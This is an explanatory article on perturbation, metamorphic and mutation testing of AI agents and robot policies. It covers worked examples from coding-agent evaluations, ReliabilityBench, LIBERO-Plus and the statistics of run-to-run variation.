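# Perturbing an AI agent's environment to find what its behaviour depends on

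## What a hidden dependency is and how a deliberate change reveals it

Perturbation testing is a way to find what an AI agent's behaviour depends on. An agent here is a language model or a robot's control policy that acts through tools or motors, observes the result, and acts again. A tester deliberately changes one feature of the agent's environment, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the agent's behaviour in the two versions. Software engineers have deliberately changed ordinary programs in this way for decades. Agents need the same kind of testing because they can pass a test for reasons that nobody meant to measure.

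In *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (July 2026), Microsoft developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz describes an evaluation meant to show which cloud provider coding agents prefer when the prompt doesn't name one. The agent picked Azure, Microsoft's own service. But the workspace ran under a user account called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path and error message the agent saw. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the agent chose Azure by default or because the word was in the path.

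An account name reaches the model as part of the working directory's path. The harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, puts the working directory and the operating system into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. Build errors then repeat the full path. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the system prompt of a small research agent named Ark, which includes an instruction to treat the workspace root given in the prompt as the only valid root for tools. Ark sends this system prompt again with every request. The model has to pay attention to the path because it needs the path to do its work.

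An agent that favours Azure anyway and an agent that follows the word "azure" would both pick Azure on that machine. Running the same evaluation a hundred more times would have measured the combined effect more precisely, but it would not have separated the two causes.

A paired run would settle whether the account name affects the agent's choice. The tester builds two copies of the workspace. One keeps the account name azureuser, and the other runs under a generic account in `/workspace/project`, the sort of neutral path that Microsoft recommends. The model, harness, prompt, starting files and tool versions are the same in both. The agent attempts the task many times in each copy, because its choice can vary between identical runs, and the tester counts how often it picks Azure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it does so in 45 of 50 runs under azureuser. If it also picks Azure in 44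 of 50 runs in the neutral copy, it favours Azure even without the name in the path. If it does so in only 15 of 50, the path accounted for most of the Azure choices in the first copy. The neutral copy alone measures the agent's default, which is what the evaluators first wanted, but measuring the effect of the account name requires both copies. A third copy, under an account named after a rival provider, would be worth adding, since a shift towards the rival would suggest that the agent follows whatever provider's name it sees.

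The article also reports that agents skipped authentication, simplified their error handling and hard-coded values when they worked in directories with names like "poc" (proof of concept), "test" or "demo". Several of the four models given the same prompts on Linux and Windows chose Microsoft's .NET framework on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft gives no run counts or rates for these cases, so they are leads more than measurements, but they are plausible and easy to check.

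### Agents, environments and what counts as hidden

The environment is everything outside the model that the model can observe or act on, including tools, files, web pages, messages and the text of the task. The ability to act is important for coding agents, which *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines as systems that work directly on software environments and can change files, processes and configurations in the normal course of a task.

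This definition is wide enough to include the harness, which people often think of as part of the agent. The harness has large effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) ran the same models under different agent frameworks and found quite different faults. Under a framework called Agno, syntax errors reached 58.5% on code-generation tasks. Under OpenHands, the main fault was damage to the integrity of the environment, at up to 53% on tasks that involved working with the system. The researchers traced this to a file interface that bundles reading with writing. Swapping frameworks changes many things at once, so a comparison like this shows that the environment matters but doesn't isolate which part of it does.

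An incidental feature is a feature of the environment that, by the task's specification, should not affect what counts as good behaviour. The account name "azureuser" was one. A hidden dependency is an effect of some feature on the agent's behaviour that the usual tests cannot show because they never vary that feature. Whether a dependency is hidden therefore depends on the tests as well as the agent. If "azureuser" did affect the agent's behaviour, running the task under another name would have revealed it.

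Many dependencies are welcome. For example, code repositories often contain a file of instructions for coding agents, commonly named AGENTS.md, that is meant to change what agents do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared runs with and without such files and found that every model ran more tests when the files were present. It also found that GPT-5.1 Mini spent extra steps searching for the files and reading them, sometimes repeatedly, although their text was already in its context. One feature can have both wanted and unwanted effects, which is a reason to look at more than one outcome.

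### Dependence stated exactly

Write Z for the feature, z and z′ for two values it can take (say, azureuser and a neutral name), e for the rest of the environment, and Y for the outcome that the tester scores. The agent's behaviour depends on Z in environment e if, for some pair of values,

P(Y | do(Z = z), e) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z′), e).

The notation do(Z = z), from causal inference, means that somebody set the feature Z to z rather than found it at that value. A company might find in its logs that agents choose Azure more often on machines with an azureuser account. Those machines probably also have Azure's command-line tools installed, Azure credentials on disk and Azure settings in the project files, and any of these could explain the pattern. If a tester changes only the account name, these other features stay the same, so they can't explain a change in how often agents choose Azure.

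In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a stricter condition for text classifiers. They write X(z) for the input one would have seen had Z been z, with all else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for practically every input and every pair of values of Z. An agent whose choices vary between identical runs would fail this condition even if Z had no effect, so for agents it makes sense to compare distributions of choices rather than individual choices. Veitch and colleagues note that this is a weaker requirement.

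Averaging across tasks can hide a dependency. In an invented example, the agent picks Azure 90% of the time on task A and 10% on task B under the name azureuser, and these figures are reversed under the neutral name. The average is 50% in both conditions, so a tester who looks only at the average will report no effect, even though the name shifts the rate by 80 percentage points on each task. Holding e fixed in the formula guards against this, because the tester then compares each task with its own variant before averaging.

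Keeping "all else fixed" still allows for the direct consequences of a change. A new account name, for example, also changes the paths that contain it and the error messages that show those paths. These effects are part of the change, because the model encounters the new name through them. A setup script that crashes because it has the old path hard-coded is a separate fault, and a tester who misses the crash will measure the effect of a broken script instead of the effect of the new name.

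People who study trained classifiers usually have a fixed collection of data and cannot go back to photograph the same cow in a desert. Veitch and colleagues therefore had to derive statistical signs of invariance that would appear in ordinary data, and these signs are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. People who test software agents can build both the original environment and the changed one, because these environments are mostly files and programs.

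### Who decides that a feature is incidental

Whether a dependency is a fault is a judgement that neither the formula nor any amount of data can settle. Veitch and colleagues are explicit that each analyst must decide, for the problem at hand, whether a dependency is spurious. For example, using a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

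Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. In one of their cases, a model seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a position that varied by hospital. Researchers agree that this is a fault, but Bell and Wang find four standards in the literature for explaining why. Depending on the standard, a model should use features that are relevant to the task, that carry over to new data, that a person would use, or that do no social or ethical harm.

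With the X-rays, all four standards lead to the same conclusion, but with agents they can lead to different ones. An account name has nothing to do with which cloud provider suits an application, so by the standard of relevance the agent should ignore it. Yet a human engineer using a machine with an azureuser account might well guess that the company already pays for Azure, and choose it for that reason. The folder named "poc" is an even harder case, because someone who builds a service in a folder marked as a proof of concept, and leaves out the login system, has arguably read the situation correctly.

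So the specification has to state which features are incidental before the runs, or the tester will be tempted to call a feature incidental only when the result looks bad. If the specification doesn't cover a feature, a perturbation test may reveal a gap in the instructions rather than a fault in the agent. This fits Microsoft's experience, where the folder name in the path tipped the decision when the prompt was as loose as "build a REST API" (a service that other programs call over the web), but a prompt that asked for a production-ready service with full authentication overrode the folder name in most cases.

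### Metamorphic testing: judging pairs when nobody knows the answer

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is right or wrong. Testers often don't have one, and they call this the oracle problem. For example, nobody can see at a glance that a route through a large network is the shortest one, or that a weather simulation has produced the right numbers.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) found a way round this in *Metamorphic Testing*. They noted that testers study the inputs that expose an error but usually discard those that pass, even though a passing input may still hold useful information. In their technique, the tester takes a passing input, makes a change whose effect they can predict, and runs the program again.

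Segura, Fraser and colleagues explain the idea in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (2016) with a program that computes sines. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 (about −8.858) and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the true value.

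Such a rule, which states how results should compare when the input changes in a known way, is called a metamorphic relation. The sine rule is an invariance relation because the result should stay the same. Sensitivity relations require the result to change, often in a stated direction. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a sensitivity relation for programs that extract facts from text. If a sentence describes an asymmetric relationship between two names and the tester swaps them, the relationship the program reports should reverse.

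A correct program must satisfy its relations, but an incorrect one can satisfy them too. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would pass the sine rule. Similarly, an agent that booked the same meeting slot regardless of the request would pass every test in which the booking should stay the same. Catching it requires a sensitivity relation, such as one requiring the booking to move when the request changes from Tuesday to Thursday.

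The example in the 1998 report closest to the azureuser problem is about linear equations, whose solution doesn't depend on the order in which they are written. Chen and colleagues took a program that solves sets of equations and put an error into the step that picks which row to work on next. The program still solved their sample set correctly, and substituting the answer back into the equations would have confirmed it. When they swapped two rows, the program reported that there was no solution, so its earlier correct answer had depended on the order of the rows.

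Language models make the oracle problem worse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list the reasons in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*: many answers to one question can be acceptable, requirements are often as vague as "be helpful", and the same prompt can produce different replies. There is decent evidence that relations still find faults under these conditions but also raise many false alarms. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models, using 36 relations for language tasks. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The group checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 62% were real. In the rest, a rewording had accidentally changed the meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable.

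Those were single questions with single answers, but an agent takes a long series of actions, and two runs can reach equally good results by different routes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares end states, meaning the condition of the environment when the agent stops. For example, two descriptions of a task form a pair if both should leave the same meeting in the calendar, regardless of the steps the agent takes.

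### Mutation testing: planting a fault to see whether anything notices

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can detect faults. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The classic statement is *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978). An engineer makes a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, called a mutant, and runs the existing tests on it. If any test gives a different result than it did on the original program, the tests have detected the mutant. If none does, they would also have missed a real bug of that kind.

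Jia and Harman show it with a line of code:

`if (a > 0 && b > 0) return 1;`

The mutant has `||` (or) in place of `&&` (and). Both versions return 1 when a = 1 and b = 1, and neither does when a = −1 and b = −1. An engineer with only these two tests would see both pass and couldn't tell whether the program checks both numbers or only one. A third test, with a = 1 and b = −1, distinguishes the two versions because only the mutant returns 1.

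DeMillo and colleagues justified using small planted faults to learn about larger ones by what they called the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors are, in many cases, also good at uncovering much more complex ones. Later experiments on small programs supported this. In one that Jia and Harman describe, tests built to detect every mutant with a single change also detected over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. The argument also relies on an assumption that Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*: a competent programmer wrote the program, so if it is wrong, it is at least close to a correct one. No programmer wrote a language model's behaviour line by line, and its faults may not lie close to correct behaviour in the same way, so the 99% figure may not carry over to agents.

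In mutation testing, some mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input, so no test can detect them, and no general procedure can identify them all. A similar problem arises when perturbing an agent's environment. If a tester renames a file that the agent never opens or lists, the agent's behaviour won't change, and the tester learns nothing about how the agent handles file names.

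### Both ideas applied to the environment

Metamorphic testing changes a program's input, while mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests and their inputs fixed. This distinction is less clear for an agent, because its environment is both input and part of the program. For example, a tool's description is code that an engineer maintains, but it is also text that the model reads. What the model reads at step ten also depends on what it did at step nine. A tester can therefore use both methods on the environment. As in mutation testing, the tester makes one small change and checks whether the behaviour changes. As in metamorphic testing, the tester judges the pair of runs by a relation that should hold between them.

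Research on self-driving cars used this method earlier. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) cites DeepTest and DeepRoad, two projects that altered the driving scene in ways that should not affect what the car does, then checked whether its decisions stayed the same.

The basic cycle has five steps, which the "poc" folder illustrates. The tester first chooses a feature to change, here the name of the agent's working directory, which is `poc-api` in one version and `project` in the other.

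The tester then writes down how the results of the two versions should compare. Suppose the company requires every web service to ship with a login check, whatever its folder is called. The prompt may say only "build a REST API", but the fuller specification behind it makes the folder name incidental. The share of finished services that turn away a caller without credentials should therefore be the same in both versions. A sensible tester also makes a second change that should affect the result, such as a written exemption for one service that is meant to be open to anyone. If the login check appears just as often with the exemption as without it, the agent may be adding it by rote.

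Each run of either version starts from a fresh copy with fixed tool versions. Microsoft warns that harnesses and editor extensions update themselves without notice, which can shift scores, so it helps to alternate the two versions instead of running all of one on Tuesday and all of the other on Thursday. For the same reason, it is worth following the article's advice to keep a manifest with every result, listing the operating system and the versions of the model, harness and tools.

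To compare the two versions, the tester sends each finished service a request without credentials and records whether the service rejects it. The rejection counts will rarely be identical, so the tester has to judge whether the difference is larger than run-to-run variation would produce.

The last step is to follow up, and Terragni's 62% is a good reason not to skip it. The tester checks whether the rename broke something, whether "demo" has the same effect as "poc", and whether a nonsense word has no effect. Depending on the answers, the agent, the harness, the wording of the task or the test may need repair. If no gap appears, that result holds only for the prompt and setting tested. A folder name that a detailed prompt overrides may matter again under a vaguer prompt.

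## Choosing what to change and stating what should follow

The designer of a perturbation test first decides which feature to change and how the results before and after the change should compare. For example, in one *ReliabilityBench* task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger named Bob. The flight database holds two flights with free seats, one priced at 500 and the other at 300. When the agent stops, a short program checks whether the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name.

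### Writing a relation for an agent

*ReliabilityBench* uses what it calls action metamorphic relations. Each is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ is a change to the task description and ψ is the relationship that should then hold between the two end states. In most cases the checking program should simply return the same result for both:

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

S₀ is the state of the environment before the agent starts. S_f is the state after the original task, and S′_f is the state after the changed task. The checker v returns 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

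Comparing the agent's messages instead would raise false alarms, because "Done!" and "Bob is on the cheaper flight" can both follow a correct booking. Comparing its steps would also raise false alarms. Agents needed 5.4 tool calls on average for the travel tasks, and searching twice before booking is not an error.

The equation holds even when the agent fails both versions, so the tester also needs to know how often the agent succeeds on the original. The checker also tests only what its author thought to include. For the travel task, it covers the flight's status and the passenger's name, so an agent that also left the expensive flight on hold would pass. A check that nothing else changed would catch this. If the specification also restricts the agent's steps, for example by forbidding payment before the user confirms, the relation should include that restriction too.

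The table below shows six kinds of change applied to Bob's booking. The middle column gives changes that should make no difference, and the last column gives changes that should.

| Feature | Booking should stay the same | Booking should change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Reserve" replaces "book" | "Most expensive" replaces "cheapest": the agent books the flight at 500 |
| Layout | The database lists the flights in reverse order | The flights swap prices: the agent books the other one |
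| Names | The agent's workspace has a different account name | The passenger is Alice: the reservation is in her name |
| Dates | "5 January 2026" replaces "2026-01-05" | The date is 6 January: the agent books nothing for the 5th |
| Irrelevant content | The request adds that Bob likes museums | The request adds that Bob can spend at most 250: the agent books nothing |
| Tool faults | The first search times out, but a retry works | The booking service refuses every request: the agent makes no booking and reports the failure |

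Each relation holds only under certain conditions, which the tester should also write down. Reversing the list should not change the agent's choice when the prices differ, but if both flights cost 300, either is correct and the agent may reasonably pick whichever comes first. "Tomorrow" can replace "5 January" only if the agent's clock shows 4 January. Language models can draft relations like these, but a person still has to check the conditions. The names row could also include the names of tools, though renaming a tool changes the interface the agent acts through.

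### What the relations found in ReliabilityBench

The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its experiments ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. Every task came in three forms. The first was the original. The second had synonyms, reordered constraints and different date formats, and the third added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the first form to 88.1% on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

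The number of runs is small. Gemini attempted each form 160 times, and its successes fell by 14, from 155 to 141. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 attempts, so two tasks that went from always succeeding to always failing would more than explain the drop. The third form also combines several changes, so we can't tell which one caused the extra failures. Both models are now old. The result is decent evidence that harmless changes to a request can cause failures, but a poor guide to how often they do so in current agents.

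The relations in *ReliabilityBench* change only the text of the task. A separate mechanism intercepts some tool calls and returns a timeout, a rate-limit error or incomplete data. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs (98.8%) when timeouts were the only fault, and in 75 of 80 (93.8%) when rate limits were the only fault. Some agents gave up after a rate-limit error instead of trying again. Neither mechanism varies the file names, page layouts or other features that an agent comes across while working.

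### Robots that seemed to understand rewording

An agent can satisfy an invariance relation by ignoring whatever the tester changed. The best-documented case involves vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks and 81.5% with reworded instructions, but only 37.2% when the robot arm started in a different pose.

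The model may have understood the new wording, matched a few keywords, or hardly used the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues thought keyword matching unlikely, because some rewordings had replaced the keywords. To test the third possibility, they deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one on the group of tasks that LIBERO calls "object", and its success fell markedly only on the long tasks.

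They then changed the target in the instruction from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene, and updated the success check to match. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings they examined, the arm still went for the alphabet soup.

Changing the instruction to name a different target is a more informative test than leaving it blank. A model that does well with a blank instruction might still follow instructions when it gets them and guess from the scene only when it doesn't, which would be sensible. That explanation doesn't cover a model that fetches soup when the instruction asks for tomato sauce.

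Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced an instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. These are individual demonstrations without reported rates, but the paper's explanation is convincing. LIBERO's test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and scenes from training, with the objects shifted only slightly, so a model can learn which movement goes with which scene and do the task without using the instruction.

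The wording of instructions clearly affected OpenVLA-OFT on some tasks, so it did not ignore language everywhere. In the final version of the benchmark, it scored 99.0% with reworded instructions on the "object" tasks but only 53.2% on the "goal" tasks. An average over all the groups would hide this difference.

An agent's performance can also stay about the same after a change because the agent has a second source for the information it needs. Several models lost only around 10 points when the lighting changed, so Fei and colleagues blacked out the camera images to see whether the models were using them. With every image black, success fell to nearly zero, which showed that they were. With only the main camera blacked out, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded between 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. The wrist camera gave them a close view that the lighting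 barely affected.

So every invariance relation needs a sensitivity relation for the same feature. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired the two closely in *SimpleMemVLA*. Their model uses video of the robot's past actions, and in one task it has to count repeated movements. The model's count fell by one when they masked the part of the video that showed one completed repetition, but stayed the same when they masked a comparable part with no repetition in it. Without the second edit, the count might have fallen simply because part of the video was missing.

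### Scores by type of change

Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks from 14,000 candidate variants by discarding those that all or most of the models could solve, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of variants. The table shows success rates in per cent for four models trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. The figures for π0.5, a successor to π0, appear in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

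| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 68.6 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 86.7 | 74.2 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
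| All variants | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 78.4 |

Other policies from 2026 vary widely in their overall scores and weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, with 96.2% for changed starting poses but 60.9% for changed camera positions. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.0% and did worst on starting poses, at 60.8%. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT, but the overall scores do not show that the two have almost opposite strengths and weaknesses. Leap-VLA scores 77.2% for camera position and 53.5% for lighting.

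Training on the variants raises scores a great deal, but mostly for the changes the training covers. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) went from 58.1% to 95.4% on camera changes after training on the benchmark's own training set, which contains no changed starting poses. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on that set, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on changed starting poses. A high score after such training is therefore weak evidence about features that nobody has varied yet.

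The higher wording scores don't show whether the newer models follow instructions, since rewording tests only invariance. Tsagkas and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on π0.5 with a real robot arm. They trained it on pairs of skills and objects, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, then asked it to swap them. It scored 95.8% on the pairings from training and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Each attempt could earn one point for going to the right object, one for the right movement and one for finishing the task, so a model that always found the right object but got everything else wrong would score 33.3%, close to π0.5's result on the swapped pairings. When told to rotate the banana, π0.5 typically went to the banana but moved it backwards, using the noun and mostly ignoring the verb. This training included only 16 demonstrations per pairing, so a model that has seen each object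 handled in several ways may well do better.

### Checking that a variant is fair

A failure counts against the agent only if the variant changed what the tester meant to change and left the task possible. The simplest precaution is to compare everything the agent receives in the original and the variant. *ELMO* (2026) describes a flaw in LIBERO-Plus that this comparison would reveal. The benchmark's software can copy parts of a variant's file name into the instruction, so a test of a new camera position may also add camera identifiers to the text. A model confused by the extra text would then seem to have failed because of the camera position. *ELMO* restored the original instructions before running its tests.

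A person needs to check that reworded instructions are still clear. In LIBERO-Plus, one instruction is to push a plate to the front of the stove. In one variant, the plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food" and the front of the stove becomes an area for "cooking heat adjustment". Many people would hesitate over that wording, so a robot's failure on it is weak evidence that the robot can't understand ordinary paraphrases.

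The original task also needs checking, because it can reward the memorisation that the wording tests are meant to detect. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that the "cream cheese" in LIBERO is a plain blue box. A model that has memorised the movement will succeed, but one that looks for something resembling cream cheese won't find it.

Next, the tester runs a reference solution, one already known to work, in the variant. For Bob's flight, this could be a script that searches, compares prices and books. For a coding task, it could be a correct fix, which should still pass the tests. If the reference solution fails, the variant is broken or the task has become impossible.

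A reference solution shows that success is still possible after a change, but the variant may have become harder for some unrelated reason. A control agent helps to check for this. It is an agent that cannot depend on the changed feature, such as a booking script that never reads the account name, and it runs through the same harness as the agent under test. If the script fails more often after the account is renamed, the rename has done something else, perhaps broken a path or slowed a tool.

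When software generates the variants in bulk, they may have no known solution. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this case called AIProbe. It generates many environments and tasks, then uses a search program to look for a solution to each one. The search program can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. If the search finds a solution and the agent doesn't, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the search finds none, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

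A raw failure count can make an agent look much worse than it is. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and AIProbe varied the amount of lava from none to a full grid. Of the 10,000 tasks in each batch, about 6,815 had no safe route, and the agent solved all the rest. Its raw failure rate was therefore 68%, even though it made no mistakes. Mehta and colleagues then gave the agent a faulty model that left out the lava. It failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks, and AIProbe correctly attributed those failures to the agent.

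The search has limits on depth and time, so it may miss a solution that exists, although AIProbe runs a second search to check. The bigger limitation is that the search needs a simulator and a goal that a program can recognise. Nobody has a search program that can determine whether a vague request for a web service is achievable, so testers have to rely on reference solutions and human judgement for tasks like that.

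When a few doubtful variants remain, the tester can compute the score twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. The *RoboSeed* team found three tasks with conflicting success labels. The overall score was 80.01% with all three counted as failures and 80.04% with all three counted as successes, so the conflict didn't matter. If the two scores had been far apart, the team would have had to resolve the labels first.

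### When "redundant" words were doing some work

Removing information from an instruction without changing its meaning is harder than rewording it. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) cut details they considered redundant from 1,303 household instructions for simulated robots. Three annotators had to agree independently that each shortened version was unambiguous and meant the same as the original. With the shortened instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, and GPT-4o's from 49.1% to 39.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on inessential cues instead of understanding the task.

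Some of their own examples make this doubtful. They shorten "put the cup back into the fridge" to "put the cup back", which is enough only if the robot has information about where the cup came from. In a trial with a real robot arm, the full instruction specified two earphones, one from a red cube and one from a blue cube, while the short one mentioned only "the earphones". Success fell from five attempts in ten to one in ten, but the short instruction had left out both the number of earphones and their locations.

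The drop also varied with what they removed. It was 25 points for references to earlier events and 24 for exact quantities, but 14 for where an object came from. A robot can often see where an object is, but not how many the user had in mind. One would expect this pattern if some of the short instructions lacked necessary information.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation. Qu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen2.5-VL-72B to concentrate on the target object and its final state, assume nothing unstated and ignore other context. With this prompt, the model's relative loss on the short instructions shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%, which works out to a rise in success rate from about 28% to 35%. The prompt added no facts about the individual tasks, so the short instructions already contained enough information for the model to solve more of them. But it also lowered success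 on the full instructions from 43.5% to 40.0%, which suggests that the "redundant" details had been helping.

The benchmark probably mixes real weaknesses with tasks that became unclear. The annotators judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, and a missing detail is easy to overlook when the full version is in view. One way to separate the real weaknesses from the unclear tasks would be to have people carry out both versions of each task in the simulator and keep only the pairs on which they do equally well.

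### When an incidental cue tells the agent something

The folder names in Microsoft's tests raise the same difficulty. An agent that leaves out the login system in a folder called "prototype" may have read the situation correctly, as with the "poc" folder, and a test that penalises it would then penalise good judgement. The drop from 43.5% to 40.0% gives this objection some support, because the model performed worse when told to disregard context.

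The folder name is evidence of what the user wants, as the objection says, but it can be out of date, because prototypes often turn into products without anyone renaming the folder. Whether an agent may act on the name depends on what the people responsible for the project would accept, and that belongs in the specification. The answer can also differ between outcomes. A company might accept less documentation for a folder named "prototype" but still insist on a login check. The folder name is then incidental for the login check but not for the documentation, so a relation should name the outcome as well as the feature.

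If the specification doesn't cover the case, the tester should ask whoever owns it, preferably before anyone has seen the results, and add the answer to the specification. If nobody can answer, the tester can still report the dependency without calling it a fault, for example by writing that the agent builds fewer login checks in folders with this name. That finding is useful even if people disagree about whether the behaviour is bad.

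Both sides of the argument can accept that a clear instruction should outweigh a hint. To test this, the tester states in the prompt that the service is for production and needs a login check, then runs the agent in a folder called "prototype" and in one called "project". The results should now match, and if they don't, the agent is at fault on either view.

When a mistake could do serious harm, a sensible default is to treat the cue as incidental until someone decides otherwise. A missing login check can expose customer data, which is worse than the little work wasted on an unnecessary one. A team that would rather let the agent use the cue could require it to say in its final message that it left out the login check, and then test whether it does.

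## Telling a real effect from chance

Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time in its original environment. A tester runs it once there, where it succeeds, and once in a variant, where it fails. Even if the change has no effect, two such runs will disagree 32% of the time, because there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the first succeeds and the same chance that only the second does. If the change lowered the success rate to 70%, the runs would disagree 38% of the time, so a single disagreement is only weak evidence that the change had an effect.

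Taking the majority of three runs in each version, as testers sometimes do in mutation testing, removes only some of the chance differences. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs succeeds in at least two of three with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The two majorities therefore disagree 2 × 0.896 × 0.104 ≈ 19% of the time, even when the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what was changed.

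An invariance relation should therefore compare success rates, not single runs. Zheng and colleagues warn that a relation can also seem to hold over a few runs and then fail over more, and that many studies rely on one run or a handful.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for agents to fix. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and settings, running each one ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's highest and lowest scores over its ten passes through the benchmark differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent, built on Qwen3-32B, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

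Half the combinations used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers group requests still make runs differ. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

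Setting the temperature to zero also changes the agent under test. In one harness, it lowered the success rate of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who wants to learn about the agent people use should keep its normal temperature and deal with the variation by running it more times.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of an unchanged small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. Success can't fall on a task that the agent never solves, so a tester looking for harm should use earlier runs to find tasks that it solves at least sometimes. The tester should then run the original again alongside the variant, because the agent will tend to do a little worse on tasks picked for its past successes, even if nothing has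 changed.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results is much more likely to make a useless change look effective. Nguyen simulated a decision rule designed to approve a useless change at most 2.5% of the time. When the simulated tester dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results, the rule approved useless changes 32% to 41% of the time.

### Crashes and computing resources

The computers that run a test can also change its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks in computer terminals (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026), that varied only the computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a task's container (the isolated environment it runs in) as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for that task. With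 no limit, the agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher. A gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if resources made no difference.

Over part of this range, extra resources did little more than prevent spurious crashes. When Anthropic tripled the resource limit from the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but any change in the success rate was within the noise. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

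Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The agent could now also do things the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code, although the task can be solved without extra packages.

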